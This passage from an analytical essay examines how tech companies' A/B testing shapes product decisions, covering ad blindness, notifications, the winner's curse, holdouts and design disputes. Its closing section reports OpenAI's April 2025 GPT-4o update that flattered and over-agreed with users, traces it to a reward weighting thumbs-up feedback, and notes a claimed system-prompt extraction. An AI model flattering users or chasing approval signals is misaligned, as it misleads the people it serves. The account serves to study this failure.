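A company that relied on two-week tests would approve the ads and reject the cut in notifications, and after a year both decisions would look wrong. If it kept deciding this way, it would keep adding ads and notifications. Users' slow learning is therefore another reason that many launches can push a product in the same direction.

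### How Google measured ad blindness

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focusing on the Long-term*, studied how people's experience of ads on Google's search page changed their readiness to click on later ones. A fall in that readiness is called ad blindness, and a rise is called ad sightedness. Running an A/B test for longer didn't isolate either of them, because the learned effect is usually much smaller than the immediate one, which also changes with the season and with other updates. If extra ads raised clicks by 10% in March and 9% in June, the one-point drop could be due to ad blindness or to the season.

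To solve this, the researchers followed the A/B test with a period in which both groups saw the same ads. Suppose one group saw extra ads for three months while the other saw the usual number. Once both groups see the usual number, any remaining difference in how often they click must come from those three months. The researchers also compared the groups before the test to check that they started out alike.

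This method gives no results until the test is over, so the researchers added a second experiment. Google recognises a browser by its cookie, a small file stored on the user's device. Each day, the software picked a new random set of browsers from a large pool that normally got the usual ads, and gave them the test version for that day only. On day 60, for example, the researchers could compare browsers that had received extra ads for 60 days with browsers receiving them for the first time. Both groups got the same ads that day, so if users in the first group clicked on 4.7% of the ads and users in the second clicked on 5%, the 60 days of extra ads had made people 6% less likely to click.

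*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015), a shorter account for Google's data science blog, shows the results of ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, roughly following the exponential curve in the model above, and the speed was about the same for all ten. The direction depended mostly on the quality of the ads, and people who saw better ads became more willing to click. The two aspects of quality named in the abstract on Google's research site are the relevance of the ad and the quality of the page it links to.

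The evidence has gaps. There were few data points, because each took about three months to collect, and the models don't cover changes to the page's design, which were harder to predict. People also asked whether the effect might come from some peculiarity of browsers that keep their cookies for months. Hohnhold and colleagues replied that it would be odd for such a peculiarity to follow ad quality so reliably, and that larger changes had produced larger effects, as real learning would. This is a good argument that the effect exists, but weaker evidence about its size among people who often clear their cookies.

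### What Google changed

Google couldn't wait three months for every decision, so the researchers used the completed studies to predict learning from measurements available in a short test. In outline, the new launch criterion was

$$\Delta R_{\text{long}} \approx \Delta R_{\text{short}} + k_1\,\Delta\text{relevance} + k_2\,\Delta\text{page quality}$$

where $R$ is revenue and the constants $k$ come from the long studies. A change that raised revenue by 2% in the test, but lowered quality enough to predict a 3% loss through blindness, would now count as a loss of 1%.

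Google also changed its ad auction in 2011 to account for the long-term effect of showing each ad. Suppose two ads each have a 5% chance of being clicked. One advertiser bids $2.00 a click and the other $1.80, so showing their ads is worth 10 cents and 9 cents. If the first ad leads to a disappointing page that will cost Google 2 cents in later clicks, its value drops to 8 cents and the second ad wins.

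The largest effect was on phones, where Google found strong ad blindness and cut the number of search ads by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut lost revenue in the short term but was eventually good for both users and the business, though they don't give revenue figures. The size of the cut suggests that Google had been showing far too many ads on phones, although some of the excess may have come from treating phones like desktop computers.

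A criterion based on long-term revenue protects users only to the extent that annoying them reduces that revenue. It also didn't end concerns about the number of ads. In the 2019 emails described in section 2, Nick Fox complained that some mobile searches had two and a half screens of ads.

A test at the music service Pandora supports the case for longer experiments. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Huang, Reiley and Riabov (2024) divided almost 35 million listeners into nine groups that received different numbers of audio ads for 21 months. The group with the most ads heard more than twice as many as the group with the fewest. More ads led people to listen for fewer hours and on fewer days, and made them less likely to listen at all. The effect was three times as large as a one-month test would have suggested.

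Despite these results, fewer ads may not always be better for users. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) mentions a search-engine experiment by Sahni and Zhang in which people who saw more ads were more satisfied than those who saw 17% fewer. Listeners seldom want ads between songs, but somebody searching for a plumber may be glad to see an ad for one.

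### Facebook's year of fewer notifications

Facebook had the opposite problem, a change that looked bad at first. The blog post *Analytics at Meta* (2023) quotes five Meta data scientists' account of a test in which some users got only a few notifications. Visits initially fell, which suggested that Facebook had to choose between satisfying users and getting them to visit often. The data scientists suspected it could do both, and kept the test running for a year.

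App use gradually recovered, and by the end of the year the group with few notifications was using Facebook more than the comparison group. The data scientists thought that fewer disruptions had led people to open the app more often of their own accord. They advised others to send only the most relevant notifications, such as those a model predicts users would rate five out of five.

The quoted account doesn't give the size of the early loss or the final gain. Companies are also more likely to publish a long test that ends well, so we can't infer from this one how often early losses recover. A rule that ended any test with a significant fall in visits would be sensible protection against broken software, but it would have ended this test long before the recovery, and the company would have missed the gain.

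A related problem on Instagram was that clicks overstated the effect of notifications. Meta (2022) explains that a model had been used to send a daily digest to the people most likely to click, who were mostly heavy users who would have seen the stories anyway. Suppose Anna has a 30% chance of clicking a notification and a 28% chance of opening the app that day without one, while Ben's chances are 10% and 2%. Ranking by clicks would put Anna first, although a notification adds only 2 percentage points for her and would add 8 for Ben. Meta began to look for people whose behaviour a notification would change and, by its own account, sent substantially fewer notifications without a decline in engagement.

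Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a later system that lowers the score of repetitive notifications, such as several about the same author. Meta says this significantly reduced the number of daily notifications and raised the click rate. But the click rate can rise simply because the notifications people click least are gone. For example, if a user goes from clicking an average of 2 out of 10 notifications to 1.5 out of 5, the click rate rises from 20% to 30% while the number of clicks falls by a quarter. Only a comparison of total visits over a long enough period would show whether people had been better off with more notifications.

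### Changes that clash

Two changes can be harmless separately and harmful together. Imagine that one team adds a row of videos above the search results and another adds a box of related questions. Either one still leaves the first ordinary result visible on a phone, but together they push it off the screen. (OpenAI had a similar problem with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which combined training changes that had looked harmless one at a time.)

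If the box is tested after the videos have launched, the test will detect the problem, because both of its groups already have the videos. The problem is most likely to be missed when the two tests run at the same time. If each test includes a random 0.1% of Google's users, only one user in a million gets both changes. With the 1.85 billion users in Google's 2019 target, that is 1,850 people, far too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Section 2 estimated that roughly 650 tests run simultaneously, which makes about 211,000 pairs.

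Most of those pairs surely don't interact, since a change to spelling correction has little to do with the colour of a map. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* assumes that Netflix's tests don't affect each other, and defends this as reasonable for modest changes to different parts of the service. The assumption is less safe for changes that compete for the same space or for the same minutes of users' time. Spotify's *Cumulative holdback evaluation* warns that ten gains of 1% may not add up to 10%, partly because new features can take use away from each other.

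### Why winners are worth less than they measured

Because of the winner's curse described in section 1, the gains from separate launches would often add up to too much even if no two changes interacted. Given a measured effect $\hat\Delta$, the expected true effect, in a formula that Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) apply to Netflix's tests in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, is

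$$E[\Delta \mid \hat\Delta] = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}\,\hat\Delta + \frac{\sigma^2/n}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}\,\mu$$

Here $\mu$ is the average true effect of the company's ideas, $\tau^2$ is the variance of those effects, and $\sigma^2/n$ is the variance of the noise in the test. If the average idea has no effect and the two variances are equal, both fractions are one half and the expected true effect is half the measured one. For a change that measured +0.2%, the best estimate is +0.1%. If the average idea is slightly harmful, at −0.05%, the estimate drops to +0.075%.

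YouTube's 150 changes in 2016, at 0.2% each, compound to a 35% increase. If the noise in its tests had been as large as the spread between its ideas, the true increase would have been about 16%. YouTube may well have run tests large enough to avoid most of this error, but the published figure doesn't include the information needed to check.

A stricter launch rule doesn't remove this error. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas whose true effects average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1%, and that the noise in each test is also 0.1%:

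| Launch rule | Launches | Sum of measured gains | Sum of true gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only statistically significant gains | 83 | 22% | 11% |
| Any measured gain | 500 | 56% | 28% |

Both totals are twice the true improvement. The strict rule overstates each change by about 0.13 percentage points, against 0.06 for the loose rule, and its total error is smaller only because it launches fewer changes. The loose rule produces more than twice as much real improvement, which is why Sudijono and colleagues argue that the usual significance threshold is too strict for a company that wants to maximise a metric. In one of their simulations, the strict rule missed nearly 80% of the possible gain.

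This advice is risky if launches also have undetected harms. If each launch lowers a guardrail metric by 0.05%, the strict rule's 83 launches lower it by 4% in total, and the loose rule's 500 lower it by 22%. The paper mentions some harms of this kind, such as the growing complexity of the product, and notes that they are hard to measure. By the paper's calculation for one Netflix programme, the strict threshold would suit a company that weighted losses about 60 times as heavily as gains. That weighting seems extreme for viewing figures, but perhaps not for a rare, serious harm.

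### Corrections for the lucky part

At Airbnb, Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, addressed this bias in the total effect of launched features. For an idea with true effect $a$, test noise $s$ and a launch threshold $c$, the average contribution to the overstatement is

$$s\,\phi\left(\frac{c-a}{s}\right)$$

where $\phi$ is the normal density, as in section 6. If a company tests 1,000 ideas that do nothing, with noise of 0.1%, about 25 of them will pass the usual significance test by luck. Their measured gains will add up to almost 6%, all of it false. Ideas whose true effect lies right at the threshold add the most to the error, because they often pass only when luck helps.

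In practice nobody knows $a$, so the correction has to use an estimate. A reader sceptical of Airbnb's method asked the statistician Andrew Gelman about it, and Gelman answered in *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner’s curse”* that the right approach was a multilevel model. This model estimates all the effects together and pulls each one towards the average, as the formula in the previous section does.

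The error matters most when managers use these totals to compare teams. According to Amazon's *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), it can distort how a company divides its resources. Two hypothetical teams have equally good ideas, whose true effects have a standard deviation of 0.1%. Each team tests 100 ideas and launches the half with positive results. The careful team runs large tests with noise of 0.05%, and the hasty team runs small ones with noise of 0.2%. The careful team reports a total gain of 4.5%, and its actual gain is 3.6%. The hasty team reports 8.9%, but its actual gain is only 1.8%. A manager who trusts the reports will reward the hasty team, which may lead both teams to run small tests the next year.

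Amazon's method solves this if the company has the right beliefs about how good its ideas generally are, but teams may disagree about that, especially for a new type of product. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) proposes another version of the correction at Meta and points out that selection also makes the usual confidence intervals invalid. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studies the same error when a company tests several versions and launches the best. If five versions have no effect and each estimate has independent noise of 0.1%, the best will appear to gain about 0.12% on average.

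Netflix uses a method that doesn't depend on assumptions about its ideas. *Evaluating Decision Rules*, the study of 123 past tests from section 1, splits the users in each test into parts. With ten parts, analysts would apply the launch rule to nine, measure the winner's gain on the tenth, and repeat this until each part has been used once for measurement. Luck in the first nine parts doesn't carry over to the tenth, so the measured gain is close to the truth, or slightly below it because the rule has fewer users to work with. Adding more tests makes the uncorrected total more precise but doesn't remove its bias.

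The correction changed which rules looked best. One rule accepted a change if either the old or the new short-term metric was significant. Before the correction, it seemed far better than a rule based on the new metric alone, but afterwards the two were about equal. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* estimates that Netflix's new rule would have increased the total gain in the long-term metric by 33%. This estimate is uncertain, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09, and it may still be slightly too high because the analysts had tried several rules. They recommended the rule anyway because it was easy to adopt.

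Uncorrected totals can also favour clickbait. People who click a lot are more likely to keep their subscription, so if chance puts a few extra heavy users in one group, both clicks and subscriptions are higher in that group. Over many tests, clicks then seem to predict subscriptions, even if changes that increase clicks don't keep any extra subscribers.

Better estimates can improve launch decisions as well as the accounts. In *Improving Treatment Effect Estimators Through Experiment Splitting*, Coey and Cunningham (2019) estimated that in Facebook's tests, launching according to their corrected effects would raise the total gain by 40% compared with using the raw ones. Most of the improvement came from using several metrics together, since the effect on one can help estimate the effect on another. If a change appears to raise comments but related metrics haven't moved, the gain is more likely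 to be luck.

### What a holdout can and can't show

A holdout can reveal delayed effects, clashes between changes, and the small losses described in section 1. *Don’t be a Holdout holdout*, by Statsig, which sells testing software, reports that most product teams on Facebook's main app withhold changes from 1% to 5% of users for six months. They then compare those users with everyone else, end the holdout, and start again with a new group. The schedule matches Facebook's goal-setting and performance reviews.

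A six-month holdout would have been too short to show the final gain in the notification test. Restarting the holdout every six months also hides slow drift. If a guardrail metric loses 2% every half-year, each new holdout will show only a tolerable 2% loss, while the total loss after five years is 18%.

Since 2013, Facebook has randomly assigned some new users to a group that gets almost no ads. In 2022 this group made up about 0.5% of all users, or 14.5 million people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, several of them Meta employees, compared it with ordinary users. The ordinary users spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, possibly because some ads lead to other sites.

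The researchers then offered 53,166 people in 13 countries money to give up Facebook for a month, and carried out a random 2% of their choices so that the answers had consequences. The median person who saw no ads wanted $31.95, and the median person who saw ads wanted $31.04, a difference well within the margin of error. The same holdout therefore supports quite different conclusions depending on the metric. A decade of ads had noticeably reduced the time people spent on Facebook, but had little or no effect on how much money they would accept to leave it. The survey could reliably detect only a difference of about 10% in that amount.

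A holdout requires the company to maintain old code, and it also needs enough users. *Rethinking measuring experimental impact*, from Eppo, another vendor, notes that a useful holdout can require millions, which a small company may not have. If the holdout covers safety fixes, the company also knowingly withholds protection from the people in it.

Changes in what friends post reach people in the holdout too, just as publishers' angrier posts did in section 4. If a series of launches leads people to post 10% less about their own lives, a holdout user's feed will also contain almost 10% fewer personal posts. Comparing the two groups will show any difference in how much they post, but hardly any of the drop in the personal posts they see.

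The comparison also can't detect a harm that the company doesn't measure, or one that affects both groups equally. If a scandal drives away 3% of users, it will probably drive away about 3% of the holdout too. Hohnhold and colleagues list a similar limitation in ads, where randomising users can't show how advertisers and publishers respond. People in Facebook's no-ads group have seen almost no ads there, but they still read posts from publishers who depend on advertising, so their experience doesn't show what Facebook would be like if nobody saw ads.

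## Google, Facebook and Instagram: test results against design judgement

A long holdout corrects some of the errors of short tests, but it still covers only what the company measures. Some designers say that people in a company that tests everything stop trusting their own judgement about whatever the tests leave out. Experimenters reply that people still use judgement, but now mostly to choose the metrics. Google, Facebook and Instagram have each had a public dispute related to this question.

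### Forty-one shades of blue

Douglas Bowman, Google's first visual designer, resigned in March 2009 and explained why in a blog post, *Goodbye, Google* (Stopdesign, 2009). He wrote that a team that couldn't decide between two blues was testing 41 shades between them, and that he had to prove his case in a debate over whether a border should be 3, 4 or 5 pixels wide. In his view, data had become a crutch for every decision and kept Google from making daring ones.

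Marissa Mayer, one of Google's first employees, devised the test because she didn't trust her own judgement. According to List Apart's *There Is No Data vs. Intuition*, her intuition was to split the difference between the two finalists, but this left her uneasy. Curzon writes in *Marissa Mayer* that if she wasn't convinced about a change, it didn't happen. So as a manager she had the power to pick a blue herself, but she chose to run an experiment instead.

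Such an A/B test can measure clicks, later searches and revenue, but not the value of a design that nobody has built. Bowman worried about the designs that a company like Google would never try. He didn't claim that the test would choose the wrong blue, and he admitted that he couldn't point to financial failure or a shrinking number of users as proof that Google was wrong.

Irene Au, Google's director of user experience, answered Bowman in TechRadar's *The secrets of Google's design team*, saying that barely perceptible changes to colours could have a dramatic effect on usage and revenue. Her other reason for using data was that engineers vastly outnumbered designers at Google, so the design team couldn't be closely involved in every project. She also said that data was more useful for refining an established concept than for conceiving a new one, which is close to what Bowman had been saying.

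Later evidence supports Au on the narrow question of colour. *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a 2013 test in which Bing changed three font colours. People completed tasks more often and more quickly, and revenue rose by more than $10 million a year. Bing's team doubted such a surprising result, so they repeated the test with 32 million users and saw the gain again.

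Repeating the test matters even more with 41 versions. Suppose each shade gets a million users, 10% of whom click, and colour makes no difference. The standard error of each group's click rate is 0.03 percentage points, and the highest of the 41 rates will on average be about 2.2 standard errors above the mean. The winning blue would therefore seem to raise clicks by about 0.65%, and a team without a second test could easily mistake this for a real effect.

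### Facebook's abandoned News Feed

In March 2013 Facebook announced a redesigned News Feed with bigger photos and more prominent video. Julie Zhuo, a director of design, presented the new look at the launch event (MIT Technology Review, 2013). Facebook never released it to all users, and a year later began to roll out a simpler version. Adweek's *Why Facebook Scrapped Its March 2013 News Feed Redesign* (2014) reproduces the public argument that followed.

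Dustin Curtis, a designer and blogger outside the company, had used the 2013 version and thought it much better. Several people had told him that users who got it spent less time on the site and so saw fewer ads, because the feed was so good that they no longer felt the need to browse friends' profiles and event pages. Curtis concluded that Facebook had given up a better product for short-term numbers. He also quoted the remark "We are slaves to the numbers," which he had overheard from a supposed Facebook employee in a coffee shop.

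Zhuo replied that the old design would have increased revenue, and that Facebook dropped it because it was worse for most people. She had a sharp 27-inch monitor, but many users had small, low-resolution screens, and a single story might not fit on a 10-inch netbook. People without a trackpad or scroll wheel had to drag the scrollbar further. With the design, people also shared less, talked less with friends and had a harder time getting to their groups. Most people who saw it told Facebook they didn't prefer it to the existing one.

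The two accounts contradict each other on revenue. Zhuo was in a much better position to know, but she was also defending her employer. On the other points, she and Curtis may be describing the same data. People who visit fewer pages outside the feed may be satisfied with the feed or may find the other pages harder to reach, and the number of visits is the same in both cases.

Splitting the result by screen size would help show whether Zhuo or Curtis is right. Suppose three quarters of users have small screens and visits to other pages fall by 3% overall. If Zhuo is right, visits might fall by 4% on small screens and not at all on large ones. If Curtis is right, they should fall on large screens too, perhaps by more, since the design looked its best there. Neither published that comparison.

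The survey result is also weaker than it sounds. If 40% of people prefer a new design, 25% prefer the old one and 35% don't care, the new design wins comfortably among those with a preference, but most people don't prefer it. People also tend to favour what they are used to.

Neither side said who made the decision. Still, Zhuo's reply counts somewhat against the idea that testing leaves designers without a say, because she was a designer who had started the project and changed her mind. She learned from the test about people whose equipment was very different from hers, which would have been hard to learn from her own screen. But she didn't think the data could produce the next design. Years later, in GV's *Facebook Veteran Julie Zhuo*, she advised designers to "diagnose with data and treat with design".

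### Instagram's full-screen feed

In 2022 Instagram tested a version of its app that opened to full-screen photos and videos, much like TikTok. The test had reached only a "small percentage" of users, according to 9to5Mac (2022), when Kylie Jenner and Kim Kardashian posted a meme asking the company to "Make Instagram Instagram again". Within days Adam Mosseri, who by then ran Instagram, announced that the company would withdraw the design.

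In his interview in Platformer's *Instagram walks back its changes*, he separated several complaints that critics had combined: the full-screen design, the growth of video, posts from accounts people didn't follow, and creators reaching fewer people. Instagram had different evidence on each complaint and treated them differently.

User complaints about the full-screen design matched the test results. Mosseri said that "people are frustrated and the usage data isn't great". Complaints about video did not match usage. People said they wanted photos, but for years they had been sharing more video and interacting with it more, and Instagram kept its emphasis on video. Mosseri thought that only a minority of the shift came from Instagram's own choices. He pointed to India, where a price war made mobile data cheap and video grew much faster than total time online. This is reasonable evidence of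 real demand for video, but it doesn't show how much video people wanted in Instagram's feed.

He said that a post from an unfamiliar account should delight people and that this wasn't happening often enough, so Instagram would temporarily show fewer recommended posts. He gave no usage figures for these posts, and the decision looks to have been made largely by judgement. *Instagram admits it has been feeding us too many mediocre videos* (Hearing, 2022) treats the decision as part of the same U-turn. But the retreat was limited. Mark Zuckerberg had just said that recommendations made up about 15% of what people saw on Facebook, and a higher share on Instagram, and that the figure would reach around 30% by the end of 2023.

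Because the full-screen test covered so few users, most of the people complaining in public had probably never used that design. Comparing complaint rates in an experiment can show how many complaints the new design causes. If 6% of the test group complain in a given week and 5% of people with the old design do, the new design accounts for only about a sixth of the test group's complaints. Complaints can also fade. When Microsoft's MSN home page began opening a link in a new tab, 20% of feedback messages on the first day concerned that change, most of them negative. Kohavi and colleagues report that the share fell to 4% in the second week and 2% after that, while the gain in clicks lasted.

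So the withdrawal of the full-screen feed doesn't show that Instagram would have acted on complaints alone, because the data also counted against the feed. When user complaints and the data conflicted over video, Instagram followed the data.

### Why measured effects tend to win

Andrew Bosworth, a long-serving Facebook executive, wrote in *Data Downfalls* (2010, updated 2020) that people at the company "settle arguments here with data one way or another". He had taken part in countless discussions of a feature's merit that took longer than building the feature would have. He also warned that when a cost is easy to measure and a benefit is not, people easily let the data they have outweigh the data they don't.

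Bosworth's example is Facebook's photo viewer. At first, viewing each photo in an album loaded a new page with a new ad. A faster viewer would let people browse without reloading the page. Facebook could calculate in advance how many page views and how much ad revenue it would lose, but it had no figure for the benefit of a feature it hadn't launched. It launched the viewer anyway because the team had a strong sense that the benefit would outweigh the losses. Bosworth thought a leader willing to push teams past such local losses was crucial, which suggests that he didn't expect the usual process to do it.

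Performance reviews add to the pressure. A team might have to choose between spending half a year on 20 small changes, each with a 10% chance of raising the main metric by 0.3%, and spending it on one redesign with a 10% chance of raising the metric by 10%. The redesign has a higher average gain, 1% against 0.6%. But the small changes give the team an 88% chance of having at least one gain to report at its next review, compared with 10% for the redesign. A sensible employee might well choose the small changes without believing they are better for the company.

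The people interviewed for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) promote ethical practice inside technology companies, and they felt pressure to produce quantitative evidence for concerns that are hard to measure. Several were defining fairness metrics because their company rewarded work through metrics. One recalled early advice that getting the chief executive to adopt a fairness measure as one of the company's north star metrics "would have just changed everything". When interviewees showed product teams how a model performed for different groups of people, the teams asked what target they had to hit.

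*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) found that ethics teams lacked authority over product decisions, and that companies rarely prioritized issues that didn't fit regulation or product quality. But it also describes how teams added measures of fairness and toxicity to the company's A/B testing software, where engineers saw them beside the business metrics for every change, and checking them became a normal part of the job. A concern can gain a lot of influence once somebody measures it. This helps with concerns like toxicity that people can measure fairly well, but it doesn't help a designer who thinks a page has become ugly or a researcher who thinks a feature will slowly make people less informed.

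We can't tell from these interviews whether the same staff would have had more influence in a company that didn't test. People without authority get ignored in all sorts of organisations. And an objection without a metric can strongly influence a decision if someone with authority makes it, as the Facebook executives' worry about Girl Scouts did.

### The experimenters' reply

Ron Kohavi, who led experimentation at Microsoft, and others who run these systems claim only that judgement is unreliable for predicting the effects of a particular change. The success rates in section 1 support this. The effects are also too small to see without measurement. At Bing, successful changes typically improve a key metric by 0.1% to 1.0%.

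They also argue that without tests, the most senior person's opinion usually wins. According to Curzon, Google had someone with that power. A junior designer with a good test result has at least some evidence to set against a superior's taste, and Au made a similar point when she said that some people find the culture of data empowering. But this depends on who gets to run tests and choose what they measure. If the same senior person picks the metric, the junior designer may gain little.

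Interpreting a test result also takes judgement, because more of the winning tests are false positives when few ideas work, as section 1 explained. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that if a third of ideas work, a significant gain is real 89% of the time. But they estimate that perhaps one experiment in 500 at Bing produces a true breakthrough from a small change, and at that rate the probability falls to 3.1%. Two teams with identical data should therefore reach different conclusions if one is testing an ordinary idea and the other a supposed breakthrough, and somebody has to decide which kind of idea each team is testing.

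Most of the judgement, however, goes into the metrics. An experimenter interviewed for *Continuous Experimentation and Human Factors An Exploratory Study* (2023) said that experiments aren't valuable without good metrics and that "it all boils down to metrics". Teams that build products on language models have the same experience. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), fourteen participants described turning qualitative observations, often of qualities they called "fluffy" but critical, into something they could test. One used software to pull out specific problems but added, "I'm the one ultimately deciding." *From More to Better* (2026) recommends giving each metric a clear role in advance, so that a rare but damaging failure might block a launch while a weakness in one narrow task might only guide further work. There was disagreement about how to limit the growing number of metrics. Google's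 written guidelines for quality raters are an older example of building judgement into a measure.

This reply is partly convincing, but choosing a metric takes a different kind of judgement from looking at a finished product. The person who chooses the metric has to anticipate problems, whereas a designer looking at the page may notice one that nobody anticipated. For example, in a later version of the MSN test, with more than 12 million users, search results opened in a new tab, and clicks per user rose by 5%. Kohavi and colleagues call this one of the best features MSN ever introduced for engagement. It may also have been convenient for readers, but a home page that stays open behind every new tab will get extra clicks from people who would rather have moved on.

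Amazon combined automated testing with human judgement to place a credit-card offer. In 2004, software that tested content for the home page kept giving the offer the top slot because the few people who clicked on it were very profitable. The software could only compare offers for that slot, but somebody asked whether the home page was the right place for this one. Amazon moved it to the shopping cart, where it showed customers what they would save on the items they were about to buy. An experiment showed that the move was worth tens of millions of dollars a year.

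### Company performance and the size of ideas

Testing has made some companies a lot of money. Two small changes at Bing each took days to develop and raised ad revenue by about $100 million a year. Microsoft reported in October 2013 that its search advertising revenue had grown by 47%, and Kohavi and colleagues attribute a significant part of that growth to the two changes. Some changes also helped users. In a test with 3.8 million affected users, Bing stopped malicious software from inserting ads into its pages, and people found results faster and came back more often.

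These results are for single changes, which the experimenters picked because they were impressive. They don't show how Bing would have done with fewer tests and more designers. *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2013) reports that Bing's use of experiments had grown exponentially, to more than 200 at once. But a growing company can afford both more tests and more staff, so the fact that testing and revenue grew together is weak evidence that one caused the other.

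Kohavi and colleagues share part of Bowman's worry about the kinds of ideas companies try. They call the risk "incrementalism" and recommend a portfolio of many small changes and some big bets. A big bet is harder to test fairly because it changes many things at once and the first version usually has faults. Facebook's 2013 design combined larger photos, which remained in the 2014 version, with a layout that worked badly on netbooks. If Facebook had judged the design by one overall result, it would have rejected both. Zhuo's team went back and kept the part it believed in, which it wouldn't have done by following a fixed rule for approving launches.

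Facebook's original News Feed is probably the best example of a large change that the wrong metric could have stopped. Bosworth recalls that it reduced page views, because people no longer had to visit each friend's profile, but that nobody at the company cared. They wanted people to post more, and activity doubled almost overnight. Users complained loudly. If page views had been the main metric, both the data and the complaints would have counted against News Feed, as they did against Instagram's full-screen feed, and Facebook might have dropped its most important product.

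### How to tell whether judgement has moved or gone

A company could use its own launch reviews to check whether design judgement still affects its decisions. Suppose 200 changes tested well, and 40 of them drew an objection that was not based on a metric. If reviewers stopped 2 of those 40 and 8 of the other 160, both 5%, the objections made no difference. If they stopped 15 of the 40, judgement still affected decisions. The company could also check how many objections later became metrics, and how long that took. A delay of a few weeks would support the experimenters, but a delay of several years could let many harmful launches through.

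A low number of objections would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the launches were good or that staff had learned not to bother objecting. Interviews with former employees would help, although people who leave tend to be the unhappy ones, as Bowman's post illustrates.

Records like these would measure how much influence judgement has, but not whether it should have more. To find that out, a company could choose at random whether to follow the reviewers or the test results when they disagree about a launch. After a year it could compare the outcomes, including some that the original tests didn't measure. To study how testing affects ideas, researchers could take companies that started testing at different times and compare how many large redesigns each attempted before and after it started.

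The authority to use judgement can also pass from one person to another. At Google, Bowman lost influence over details that a designer would normally settle, while Mayer could still decide what to test. At Facebook, Zhuo still helped shape the next design but accepted the test results on the last one. Mosseri could reduce recommendations because he thought they weren't good enough, but a junior designer at Instagram probably could not have done so for the same reason. In April 2025 OpenAI had to weigh good test results against the doubts of its own expert testers, and it launched the update.

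## OpenAI: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them much more than the old one, a fault known as sycophancy. Three days later OpenAI began to withdraw it. The company then published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an unusually detailed account of how it had trained, tested and approved the update. The process had a lot in common with a social media platform's, including an A/B test whose good results decided the launch.

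### How OpenAI updated ChatGPT

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, staff tested many small changes to the training process separately, combined them into a single model, and evaluated that model for launch.

OpenAI starts with a base model and adjusts it using a broad set of ideal responses. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the responses are scored on several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI has to decide how much each signal counts, much as engineers at X choose ranking weights.

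A finished candidate went through these checks:

| Check | What it covered | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Evidence |
| Expert testing ("vibe checks") | How the model felt to experienced staff who talked to it at length | Advice |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Could block a launch |
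| Tests for hallucination and deception | False or misleading answers | Mostly tracked progress |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Evidence |

For its most capable models, OpenAI also checked for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons. These checks were a formal barrier against users with bad intentions, but OpenAI had no equally firm way to stop a model that encouraged a well-meaning user's bad idea.

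### A reward that favoured agreement

The April update combined changes to how feedback was used, to memory and to data freshness, among others. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory also seemed to worsen sycophancy in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

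OpenAI hasn't published the weights, but an invented example shows how this could happen. A user asks whether to open a café that serves soggy cereal, and the model writes one candid answer and one flattering one. The primary signal gives them 0.8 and 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.3 and 0.7. If $w$ is the weight on thumbs, the total reward is

$$R = (1-w)\,r_{\text{primary}} + w\,r_{\text{thumbs}}$$

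| Weight on thumbs | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

The order changes when $w$ passes one third. Training repeats such comparisons over many prompts, so even a small advantage for flattery can change how the model usually answers.

By the same arithmetic, testing each change separately could miss the problem. The candid answer starts with a lead of 0.20. If each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.08, any two leave the candid answer ahead by 0.04, but all three put the flattering answer ahead by 0.04.

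The reward may not be the only cause. ChatGPT's system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users don't normally see, may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the update's prompt, which he said included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preference. Nobody at OpenAI confirmed his text, but Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer there, as saying the update launched "with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". OpenAI's long account doesn't list the prompt among the causes.

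### The launch decision

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether these subjective doubts alone justified holding back an update with good results. It launched the update, and a week later called that decision "the wrong call".

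On his blog, Willison (2025) took the account's passage on vibe checks as further evidence that the whole AI industry runs on "vibes". In this case, though, OpenAI should have given the vibe checks more weight.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, add details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful by their scores for intelligence and safety. The version that did best in the A/B test became known internally as HH. The table sets the two accounts side by side and gives the unnamed sources behind the Times's version:

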